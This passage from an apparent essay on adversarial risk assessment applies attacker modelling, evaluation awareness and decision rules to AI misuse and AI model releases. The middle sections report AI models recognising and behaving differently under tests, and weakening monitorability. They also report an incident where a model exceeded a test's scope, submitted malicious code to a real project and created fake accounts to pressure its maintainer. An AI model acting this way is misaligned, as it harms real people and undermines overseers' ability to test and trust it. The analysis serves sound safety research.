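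The benefit of choosing at random depends on keeping the choice hidden. If attackers discover which route the defender has protected, they take the other one, and the expected harm is 9/14 × 60 + 5/14 × 100, or about 74. That is worse than openly protecting the first route. With these numbers, choosing at random is better than openly protecting the first route only if the chance of discovery is below about 56%.

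### Planning for the most harmful response

The Research Council's committee suggested several ways to make attackers' choices an output. The National Academies' chapter on remedies, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, describes a defender-attacker-defender model with three steps. First, the defender invests in defences that attackers can see. The attackers then choose the attack with the highest expected damage. Finally, the defender limits the damage with whatever the earlier investments made available.

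The investment is *d*, the attack is *a* and the response is *m*. *D*(*d*, *a*) is the damage before the response, and *M*(*d*, *a*, *m*) is the part that the response prevents, so *D* − *M* is the damage that remains. For each investment, the analyst finds the best response to each attack, and then the attack that leaves the most damage after that response. The analyst recommends the investment that makes this worst-case damage smallest.

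Suppose the defender in the two-route example could instead spend the money on a response team that halves the harm after an attack on either route:

| Defence | Harm if attackers keep to 0.8 and 0.2 | Harm if attackers see the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the first route | 20 | 60 |
| Protect the second route | 82 | 100 |
| Response team | 46 | 50 |

Protecting the first route is clearly best if the probabilities are fixed. But if attackers adapt, the team is best even though it prevents nothing, because attackers can't avoid it by switching routes.

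*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) develops a model of this kind for bioterrorism. According to an appendix to the National Academies report, officers and staff at the Naval Postgraduate School had used related methods to analyse more than a hundred infrastructure systems since 2001. This is good evidence that such models are practical, but it doesn't show that real attackers behave as the models assume.

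The main weakness is that the defender may not know what attackers want. DHS pointed out that some want money or publicity, and that some are bad at judging which attack would do the most harm. The committee replied that a different aim can only help the defender, because any other choice does less damage than the worst one. That is true for a given defence, but the defender may have bought the wrong defence. If attackers always take the first route out of habit, protecting that route would limit the harm to 10, while a defender who bought the response team instead would suffer 50.

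### Estimating how attackers decide

Adversarial risk analysis is meant to avoid assuming the worst. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, combined statistical risk analysis with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In standard game theory, analysts look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. To calculate one, they usually assume that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, call this assumption unrealistic when opponents hide their aims and beliefs. They also object that game theorists tend to recommend expensive defences because they assume that opponents are ruthless and calculate perfectly.

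In adversarial risk analysis, the analyst advises only the defender, who chooses the defence *d* with the highest expected value:

Σₐ *u*(*d*, *a*) π(*a* | *d*).

Here *u*(*d*, *a*) is how good the outcome is for the defender on average, and π(*a* | *d*) is the probability that attackers who see defence *d* choose attack *a*. To estimate π, the analyst models the attackers' decision, using probability distributions to represent uncertainty about their aims and beliefs. A computer draws one possible attacker from these distributions, works out that attacker's best choice, and repeats this thousands of times. The estimated probability of attack *a* is the share of draws in which it is the best choice.

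In the two-route example, the defender might think that 70% of attackers look at the defences and 30% keep to their habits. Protecting the first route then gives an expected harm of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48, and the response team gives 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 46 = 48.8. The team becomes the better choice once more than 72% of attackers look first, so the defender can now investigate whether the share is above that level.

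*Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua) describes a case with two sites. The defender has secretly split the defences equally between them, and an attack on either site fails half the time. The defender believes attackers overestimate the first site's defences. Attackers will see any defences the defender now moves, but not the original split. The best move in the simulation is to shift 15% of the total to the second site, which leaves 35% at the first. Attackers then strike the second site with 94% probability, and their attack fails about 63% of the time.

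The defender gains only if attackers hold the false belief the defender is exploiting. Attackers who know the true split will strike the first site and succeed 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the defender had moved nothing.

Attackers may also try to predict what the defender will do, so the defender has to consider what the attackers expect. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely go beyond two levels of such reasoning, except in highly structured games such as chess. Rios and Rios Insua stop adding levels when the defender has no more information to include. For what remains unknown, they use a distribution that favours no option and check that the result doesn't depend on it.

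Rios and Rios Insua assume that attackers choose whatever best serves their own aims, and cite research on terrorists in support. The attackers in their model can hold mistaken beliefs, which partly meets the DHS objection, but they still have to calculate correctly from those beliefs. Banks and colleagues treat how an opponent decides as a kind of uncertainty separate from chance and from the opponent's unknown aims and beliefs. An analyst could include attackers who choose at random or by habit, but would have to guess how common they are. Brown and Cox's objection also remains, because an analyst cannot sample an attacker who knows something the analyst has never thought of.

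### Fixing the attackers' capability

Regulators can avoid predicting attackers by setting a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a site must be able to stop, including their numbers, skills, equipment and any help from insiders. This gives operators and inspectors a clear standard, just as a design event such as a broken pipe does for reactor designers. Nuclear regulators use design basis threats to decide how well plants must guard against sabotage and theft.

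The method does not require an estimate of how likely an attack is. It also works for attackers who adapt, as long as the description leaves them free to choose the time, place and tactics. Inspectors can then test a site with a team that has the stated capability and looks for the weakest point.

It is hard to decide how strong an attack to assume. If a regulator assumes five attackers, there could still be six, and attackers who learn the limit can plan to exceed it, so regulators usually keep the details secret. The choice also depends on cost and on who is responsible for defending against each kind of attack. In 2007, the US nuclear regulator left deliberate aircraft attacks out of its design basis threat because it considered protection against them mainly the job of the military and the aviation authorities. The exclusion may be a sensible division of work, but it isn't an estimate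 of what attackers can do.

In the two-route example, a regulator might assume attackers skilled enough for the first route but not for the second. The operator protects the first route and passes with a harm of 10. Slightly more skilled attackers than assumed will take the second route and cause harm of 60. An assessor should therefore also calculate the harm from attackers just above the assumed skill level, much as EDF and AREVA looked for cliff edges.

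### What does this mean for AI misuse?

People who misuse AI can respond to a safeguard by changing the model, the target or the method. Changing the model is often easiest. Murray and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both point out that other models' safeguards can fail too, so misusers have alternatives, but neither group measures how many switch or how quickly. A provider can see that a banned user has stopped, but usually can't see where the user went.

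This gap can change the value of a safeguard completely. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1,000 people successfully misuse a model each year and a new safeguard stops 900 of them. Some of the 900 move to another model and succeed there:

| Share of stopped users who succeed elsewhere | Total successes | Real reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 90% |
| 50% | 550 | 45% |
| 80% | 820 | 18% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0% |

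The provider's own records are the same in every row. To find out which row is right, the provider would have to compare records with other providers or look at crimes and victims outside its service.

Switching usually leaves attackers worse off, since most of them would already have used the other model if it had suited them better. If each success with the replacement does only half as much harm, the 80% row becomes a reduction of 54%. The table should therefore include the share of users who switch and how much they lose by switching.

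A similar problem arises in Murray and colleagues' table of cyberattacks, which gives each row its own number of attackers even though the same criminals could switch between targets and methods. If small companies become harder to extort, a ransomware gang may turn to large companies or to selling stolen passwords. An assessor who changes only the row for small companies will count the whole improvement there as a reduction in total harm. It would be better to start with one pool of criminals who can move between rows whenever the values change.

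Safeguards that each block one route can then have very uneven benefits. If the two-route example had a third route with a harm of 55, and attackers always took the most harmful route left, protecting the first route would lower the harm from 100 to 60. Protecting the second as well would lower it only to 55, but protecting all three would lower it to 10. A developer who judged each safeguard by its immediate benefit might stop after the first and miss the drop from 60 to 10 that the other two produce together. The calculation also assumes that there is no fourth route, which is hard to be sure of with a general-purpose model.

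Some measures work across many routes. A provider might choose at random which sessions its staff review closely, so that users can't tell which ones will be reviewed. If staff review one session in ten and always recognise misuse, somebody who needs 20 sessions has a 12% chance of escaping notice, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. Misusers can avoid this by splitting the work among accounts or moving to another provider, so the 12% estimate applies only to people who don't change their behaviour in response to the reviews.

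Logs of past misuse need the same care as Brown and Cox's record of attacks. A method that rarely succeeds may fail because mostly beginners use it, and a provider that doesn't know how skilled its users are can't rule this out. If it adds a safeguard against the method with the higher success rate, experts could switch to the other method and succeed even more often.

Testers can help fill these gaps if they can change their approach. The Research Council's committee recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. It contrasted this with a large US government exercise in which defenders responded to attacks scripted in advance. Testing an AI system against a fixed list of harmful requests is closer to the scripted exercise. A better test would add the new safeguard, let the testers see its effects, and give them time and a choice of other models and targets. The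 committee warned that red teams reveal weaknesses but don't directly show how to divide money between defences. Red-team results can still replace some guesses in the table, such as how often attackers abandon a protected route and which route they try next.

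## What happens when the assessment changes what it measures?

AI models and readers, like human attackers, can respond to a risk assessment. A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, so the assessor measures the wrong value. Readers may also respond to a published value in ways that make it wrong, even if it was correct when measured. The two problems need different corrections because the first arises before the number goes into the table and the second arises afterwards.

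### A car that recognised its test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the simplest example of the first problem. Regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, where a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds with the car on rollers. Volkswagen's software checked for this test using the car's speed, the air pressure, the running time of the engine and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The car ran its full emission controls if these signals matched the test and turned them down otherwise. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the cars could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

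Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. More laboratory tests would not have revealed it, because the cars would have passed them all. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

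Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that always changed the result in the company's favour, whereas AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and the effect on their behaviour is harder to predict.

### How often do AI models recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that it is being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study from 2025. Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 records of conversations and agent tasks, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall. On the agent tasks, it scored 0.95 and human reviewers scored 0.996. The models too often mistook real use for tests. Some also recognised well-known benchmarks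 by name, so publishing a test may help later models spot it.

Those models were answering a direct question, whereas newer studies look at whether models raise the possibility themselves while they work. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. It measures how often the model considered this possibility, not whether doing so changed its behavior.

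In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of the direction or size of that effect. The objection is fair, because the choice could have been to take more care, to take less, or just to word an answer differently.

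Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in AISI's report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, distinguish a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated from its belief that somebody is testing its conduct. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would otherwise avoid, so the test overstates the risk. If it thinks its conduct is being tested, it may behave better than usual, and the test then understates the risk.

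In AISI's simulated hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. But when AISI asked it afterwards what the task was for, it said an alignment evaluation 45% of the time. An assessor who wants a single awareness rate for Mythos 5 could therefore justify either 2% or 45%.

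### Does awareness make models behave better?

An OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), every model respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that a model will behave well only in tests. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

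The likely explanation is that many attempts were based on a mistaken idea of the test's purpose. When the purpose was inferred correctly, attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 46.1% for all attempts. The rate was only 22.8% when the test was mistaken for one of resistance to malicious instructions planted in the material. In that kind of test, ignoring a suspicious warning can be the right answer.

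The wrong guess may not have caused the behaviour, because a model already inclined to ignore a warning may come up with a reason to distrust it. Hsu and Arnesen also acknowledge that they could match tests with real cases only approximately, so harder test cases may explain some of the gap.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test is still useful for choosing between two models. But a risk table needs the failure rate itself, which the test overestimated here.

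A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when AISI asked Mythos 5 to find protected data in a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

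During the attack, the model referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If this mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident with a simulated internet.

During a long task, an agent cannot fit its whole history in its context window, so it periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns.

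Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. Yet with about four additions, when they asked it directly, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real did not lower its attack rate, which is evidence against assuming that models misbehave only when they think nothing is at stake. But the replay covers one incident, and it started after the model had prepared its attack. A model that had not yet made a plan might give more weight to who would get hurt. Mythos 5 might also have noticed that the replay was a simulation, regardless of the summary.

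It is also unclear whether the belief came before the plan. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid reasons only for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they call this motivated reasoning. If they are right, the model may have concluded that the maintainer was simulated because that allowed it to continue the task, and contrary evidence would then have little effect.

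Newer models did better, but it is hard to tell why. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's separate replays from a chosen point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs and three other models in 0% to 13%. In AISI's set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their conduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

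### Correcting a measured failure rate

Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share *a* of all tests. If it misbehaves at a rate *u* when it does not recognise the test, the measured rate is *m* = (1 − *a*)*u*, so

*u* = *m*/(1 − *a*).

For a measured rate of 0.1%, this gives:

| Share of tests recognised | Rate when the model does not recognise the test |
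|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 96% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 10% |

The correction grows very fast near the bottom of the table. If the model recognises every test, as Volkswagen's cars did, the formula divides by zero and the measured rate provides no information about real use.

The formula also helps with the newer Claude models. If Mythos 5.1 were as dangerous as Mythos 5 when it does not recognise a test, it would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests to lower the rate from 60% to 0.3%. Recognising 96% would lower the rate only to 2.4%. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, unless Mythos 5.1 recognised almost every test.

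A test with no failures needs different treatment, because a failure rate of zero stays zero whatever it is divided by. The upper limit of 0.3% after 1,000 clean queries assumes that every query was informative. If the model recognised 900 of them as tests, only the other 100 were informative, and the limit rises to about 3%.

A model may also mistake real use for a test. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and does so in a share *a* of test cases and a share *b* of real ones, then a measured failure rate of *m* implies a failure rate in real use of *m*(1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*). With the invented values *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2, the real rate is four times the measured one. It would be five times if the model never mistook real use for a test.

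All of this depends on the premise that misbehaviour disappears when the model recognises a test. If it instead misbehaves at a rate *v* in the tests it recognises, the measured rate is

*m* = (1 − *a*)*u* + *av*.

When *v* equals *u*, awareness makes no difference and the measured rate needs no correction. When *v* is higher than *u*, the test overstates the risk, as OpenAI's test seems to have done. For example, with *m* = 0.1%, *a* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.15%, the rate in unrecognised cases is only 0.05%. The premise may therefore fail, since recognition can leave bad behaviour unchanged or increase it. If an assessor knows only that *m* = 0.1% and *a* = 0.9, *u* could be anywhere from 0% to 1%.

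Counting failures only in the runs where the model did not recognise the test avoids the formula, but it may leave few runs. If the model recognises the test in 96% of 1,000 runs, 40 remain, and a failure rate as high as about 7% is still consistent with seeing no failures in them. The tasks in those runs may also be unusual, for example because they are shorter and give the model fewer clues.

Both approaches require a reliable measurement of *a*, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Suppose its reasoning mentions the test in 50% of runs, but it recognises the test in 90%. An assessor who uses the 50% figure will adjust a measured rate of 0.1% up to 0.2%, when the right answer under the original premise is 1%.

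For Mythos 5.2, AISI's 96% would multiply the measured rate by 25, and Anthropic's 43% would multiply it by 1.8. The two figures come from different tests and count different things, so both can be accurate. But an assessor who added a column for *a* to a risk table would have no good reason to choose either one, so for now the column would mostly show how wide the uncertainty is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company accepts that its methods for measuring awareness are imperfect.

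### When publishing a risk changes it

In the second mechanism, the assessor's number is correct at first but becomes wrong because people read it and change their behavior. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does Climate Adaptation Policy Need Probabilities?*, describe this for climate change. They add human reflexive uncertainty to the uncertainty that comes from chance and from ignorance. It exists because future warming depends on emissions, and governments and drivers can change their emissions after reading a projection of the warming.

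Dessai and Hulme consider reflexive uncertainty largely intractable for prediction. More measurements of the atmosphere can't remove it, because it comes from decisions people haven't made yet. They see more promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a given amount of warming if emissions follow a certain path.

How much this matters depends on who reads the assessment and what they can do about it. One climate report probably has little effect on the world's emissions, so a forecaster might reasonably ignore its influence. An AI risk assessment, however, may go to the one company that can change the model. Kumari reports that after Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package in an earlier incident, Anthropic planned more training to make the model stop when there is evidence of real consequences. If such training works, the failure rate that prompted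 it is a poor forecast for the next model.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a mathematical theory of forecasts that influence their own outcomes. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments then make default more likely. Write θ for the prediction, or for the settings of the model that makes it, and *D*(θ) for the distribution of outcomes after people have reacted to it. A loss function ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how bad prediction θ is when the outcome is *z*. Someone who keeps updating the prediction with the latest data chooses, in each round,

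θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₜ).

A stable point is a value of θ that this step leaves unchanged. It is the best prediction for the outcomes that it brings about itself. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated updating leads to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the distribution of outcomes can shift when θ changes by one unit. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, so that there is a single best prediction, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the prediction or the outcomes change. If people react too strongly to each update, their reaction can make the next update just as wrong, or worse.

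A self-defeating forecast is a simple case. As an illustration, suppose an agency publishes the risk that a company using a certain AI agent will suffer a data leak this year. The risk is 10% if the agency publishes a figure of zero. Each percentage point that it publishes makes companies more careful and lowers the risk by *k* points:

true risk = 10% − *k* × published risk.

If the published risk *p* is to remain true after companies have read it, then *p* = 10% − *kp*, so

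*p* = 10%/(1 + *k*).

This is the stable point. It is 6.7% for *k* = 0.5 and 4% for *k* = 1.5.

The agency may not know *k*, so it could publish a figure, measure the risk a year later, and publish the measured value as its next forecast. Starting from 5% in both cases, and remembering that a risk can't fall below zero, it would publish these figures:

| Year | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
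| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 6.88% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 6.56% | 9.06% |
| 6 | 6.72% | 0% |
| 7 | 6.64% | 10% |

With *k* = 0.5, the error halves every year and the forecast settles near 6.7%. With *k* = 1.5, the error grows by half every year until the forecast alternates between 0% and 10%, because companies relax after a low forecast and panic after a high one. Both results agree with the condition above. If the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1 and ε is *k*, so repeated updating is sure to settle only if *k* is below 1.

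An agency can also avoid the swings by moving its forecast only halfway to each new measurement. With *k* = 1.5 and a first forecast of 5%, it measures a risk of 2.5% and publishes 3.75%. It then measures about 4.4% and publishes about 4.1%, which is close to the stable 4%.

Some forecasts are self-fulfilling, like the bank's. If each published point raises the risk by half a point instead of lowering it, *k* is −0.5 and the stable value is 20%. This could happen if a published weakness attracted attackers faster than companies could protect themselves.

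### Making tests more like real use

The most direct remedy for test recognition is to make tests harder to recognise. Since 2017, the European Union has required new types of car to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. But regulators still specify details such as the length of the trip and the mix of city, country and motorway driving, so software could in principle look for that pattern too.

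AI developers can build tests from real conversations. OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations and has different models continue from the same point. If the model uses tools, a second language model makes up realistic tool responses, using a copy of the files and a record of the original session. The tested model can still notice if these responses contradict one another. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers have to keep improving their tests to keep them as convincing as before.

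Even an ordinary sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, can contain many clues. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its own sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite initial countermeasures, and had reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The safest tests are often the easiest for a model to recognise as tests. A real internet connection makes a hacking test realistic, but it also allowed Mythos 5 to target a real person. AISI no longer switches on internet access by default. One of Meta's models altered a real website's database during a test, and Meta then said that its test scenarios would no longer refer to real companies. Both changes are sensible, but they remove details that made the tests resemble real use.

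Testers can also vary what the model believes while keeping the task the same, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. If a model behaves the same whether the evidence points to a test or to real use, its awareness rate hardly matters. Comparing its behavior in the two conditions measures the effect that cheema found missing from Anthropic's report. But if testers insist in a note that everything is real, the model may become more suspicious.

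### Monitoring after release

Monitoring real use avoids most of the problem of artificial tests, because the users and their tasks are real. It can also show whether the test results were right. In OpenAI's study, monitoring showed that the models respected warnings more often than the test suggested.

The main drawback is that a failure may already have harmed people by the time it appears in the records. Rare failures take a long time to show up, and users and tasks change in the meantime, which makes it harder to compare models. OpenAI also points out that a safeguard that blocks an action hides what the model would have done next. If the company later removes the safeguard, its monitoring records will be a poor guide to the new risk.

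Searching the records is also difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and found three. This search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

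In all four incidents, Anthropic's testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model may therefore do real damage while treating the situation as a harmless test.

Monitoring may also become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening.

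### Stating the expected response

If publication changes the risk, the table can include the response as an assumption. CDC left changes in behaviour out of its planning scenarios, but the agency in the data leak example could publish one row for each response it considers plausible:

| How companies respond | *k* | Risk after publication |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore the forecast | 0 | 10% |
| They take some precautions | 0.5 | 6.7% |
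| They react strongly | 1.5 | 4% |

Companies can then see that the 4% depends on strong precautions. The table also makes the forecast easier to judge afterwards. If the agency published only "10%" and the measured risk turned out to be 5%, critics could accuse it of exaggerating, even if its warning had prevented half of the leaks.

The agency still has to estimate *k*. It could tell one group of companies that the risk is 5% and another that it is 10%, and compare the results. With *k* = 0.5, the true risks would be 7.5% and 5%. The agency would need about 1,500 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would also have to mislead both groups, since neither would be told its true risk. This method wouldn't work for a single catastrophe that might affect the whole world, because there would be no second group for comparison.

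The response can also change over time. People may tire of warnings, or learn from the first one and stay careful afterwards. A formula with a fixed *k* includes neither possibility, so the agency has to keep checking whether companies still respond as the table assumes.

An agency that cares more about preventing leaks than about accuracy might be tempted to exaggerate. With *k* = 0.5, publishing 20% would reduce the true risk to zero. But companies that noticed the exaggeration would probably take the next forecast less seriously. If *k* fell to 0.1 as a result, publishing 10% would lower the risk only to 9%, and even an honest warning would prevent few leaks.

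## How can one decide when the scenarios have no agreed probabilities?

A developer with a finished AI model has to decide what to do with it, even if its experts can't agree on how likely the safeguards are to fail. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such situations, which can lead to different choices because they use different parts of a table.

### Four rules for one release

Suppose the developer can release the model broadly, release it in stages to a growing group of customers, or withhold it. This table gives an invented loss for each case, which includes both the harm done and the benefits that people miss:

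| | Broad release | Staged release | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards hold | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Safeguards partly fail | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Safeguards fail | 100 | 50 | 30 |

The most cautious rule is minimax loss, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst loss. The worst losses are 100, 50 and 30, so the developer withholds the model.

Minimax regret instead compares each option with the best one in the same row. Regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice under the same conditions. If the safeguards fail, withholding would have been best, with a loss of 30, so broad release has a regret of 100 − 30 = 70. These are all the regrets:

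| | Broad release | Staged release | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards hold | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Safeguards partly fail | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Safeguards fail | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 70 | 20 | 30 |

Staged release has the smallest worst regret, so it is the best choice under this rule.

The developer needs probabilities to compare expected losses. With weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 for the three rows, broad release has an expected loss of 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 100 = 11. Staged release has an expected loss of 13.5 and withholding 30, so broad release is now the best choice.

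Satisficing means accepting any option that is good enough. If the developer sets a ceiling of 50 in every row, only broad release fails. The developer then needs some other reason to choose between staged release and withholding.

Each option is therefore best under one of the first three rules. A developer who follows minimax loss gives up all the benefits of the model to avoid a loss of 50 that may be very unlikely. A developer who minimises expected loss accepts a possible loss of 100 because of a 5% probability that may be a guess.

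Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose a version of satisficing that can narrow the choice further. In robust satisficing, people decide what outcome would be good enough and then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. In the release example, the choice depends on the ceiling set for a good enough outcome. If the developer counts the rows in which each option stays below the ceiling, a ceiling of 5 favours broad release (one row, against none for the other options), 25 favours staged release (two rows) and 35 favours withholding (all three rows). People who can't agree on probabilities may therefore argue about the ceiling instead.

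### Is it worth finding out first?

The value of information is the largest loss that a decision maker should accept in order to learn something before choosing. A developer who knew the true row in advance would release the model broadly if the safeguards held, release it in stages if they partly failed, and withhold it if they failed. With the weights above, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 0 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 30 = 4.5. Without this knowledge, the lowest expected loss is 11, so the developer should accept a loss of up to 11 − 4.5 = 6.5 to learn the true row.

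Real tests reveal less. Suppose a test raises an alarm in half of the cases in which the safeguards fail, partly or completely, and never when they hold. After an alarm, staged release is the best choice, with an expected loss of 27.5, compared with 55 for broad release. After a clean result, the chance of failure falls from 20% to 11%, and broad release is still best. The test lowers the expected loss from 11 to 8.25, so the developer should skip it if the delay would add more than 2.75 to the expected loss.

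In this example, the test's value is proportional to the share of problems it catches. The test would be worth 5.5 if it caught all of them, but about 0.2 if it caught only 4%, perhaps because the model nearly always recognises the test and behaves well.

A developer can also keep learning after the decision. Runge and colleagues describe how forecasters can update the weights on their scenarios as evidence comes in. Natural resource managers revise their decisions this way, and call it adaptive management.

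### When the choice changes the odds

So far, the probabilities have been the same for every option. But broad release may attract more attackers, who then find more ways around the safeguards. If the probabilities under broad release become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its expected loss rises to 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 32. This is worse than staged release at 13.5 and slightly worse than withholding. If staged release attracted just as many attackers, its expected loss would be 21, so it would still be the best option.

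A much smaller effect is enough to change the decision. If partial failures stay three times as likely as complete ones, broad release becomes worse than staged release even when it raises the chance of a problem only from 20% to 25%.

Minimax loss doesn't depend on the odds of the scenarios, because they don't change the worst cells. Regret compares options within the same row, which assumes that the row would have occurred whichever option was chosen. But if broad release attracted the people who broke the safeguards, the safeguards might have held under staged release. The developer can avoid this problem by using rows that don't depend on the choice, such as how skilled the available attackers are, and including the attackers' response to the release in the losses.

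### What if somebody changes the list?

Worst-case rules depend heavily on which rows the table includes. Suppose a colleague adds a row in which a competitor releases a similar model without safeguards. The losses in that row are 45 for broad release, 40 for staged release and 60 for withholding, because the harm happens anyway and defenders lack a good model of their own. Staged release now has the smallest worst loss, at 50, although nobody has said how likely the new row is. If its probability were 1%, it would hardly change the expected losses.

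This makes the result easy to manipulate. Someone who opposes staged release can invent a row in which it causes a disaster. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) points out that Savage, the statistician who proposed minimax regret, described several faults of such rules himself. The results can be too sensitive to improbable disasters, and people can influence them by lying about the weights they give to different futures. A view also counts the same whether one person or a thousand people hold it.

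Giving every row the same weight doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on how finely the failures are divided into rows. With equal weights, the average losses are 47 for broad release, 27 for staged release and 30 for withholding, so staged release is best. If someone splits the last row into two, one for stolen weights and one for a trick that defeats the filter, and keeps the losses the same, the averages become 60, 32.5 and 30, and withholding is best.

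Minimax regret has a further problem, because adding an option can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose the developer could also withhold the model and spend heavily on public defences. This costs 60 if the safeguards hold, 45 if they partly fail and 10 if they fail, since rival models' safeguards would then probably fail too and the defences would be useful. The largest regrets change as follows:

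| | With three options | With four options |
|---|---|---|
| Broad release | 70 | 90 |
| Staged release | 20 | 40 |
| Withholding | 30 | 30 |
| Withholding and public defences | – | 60 |

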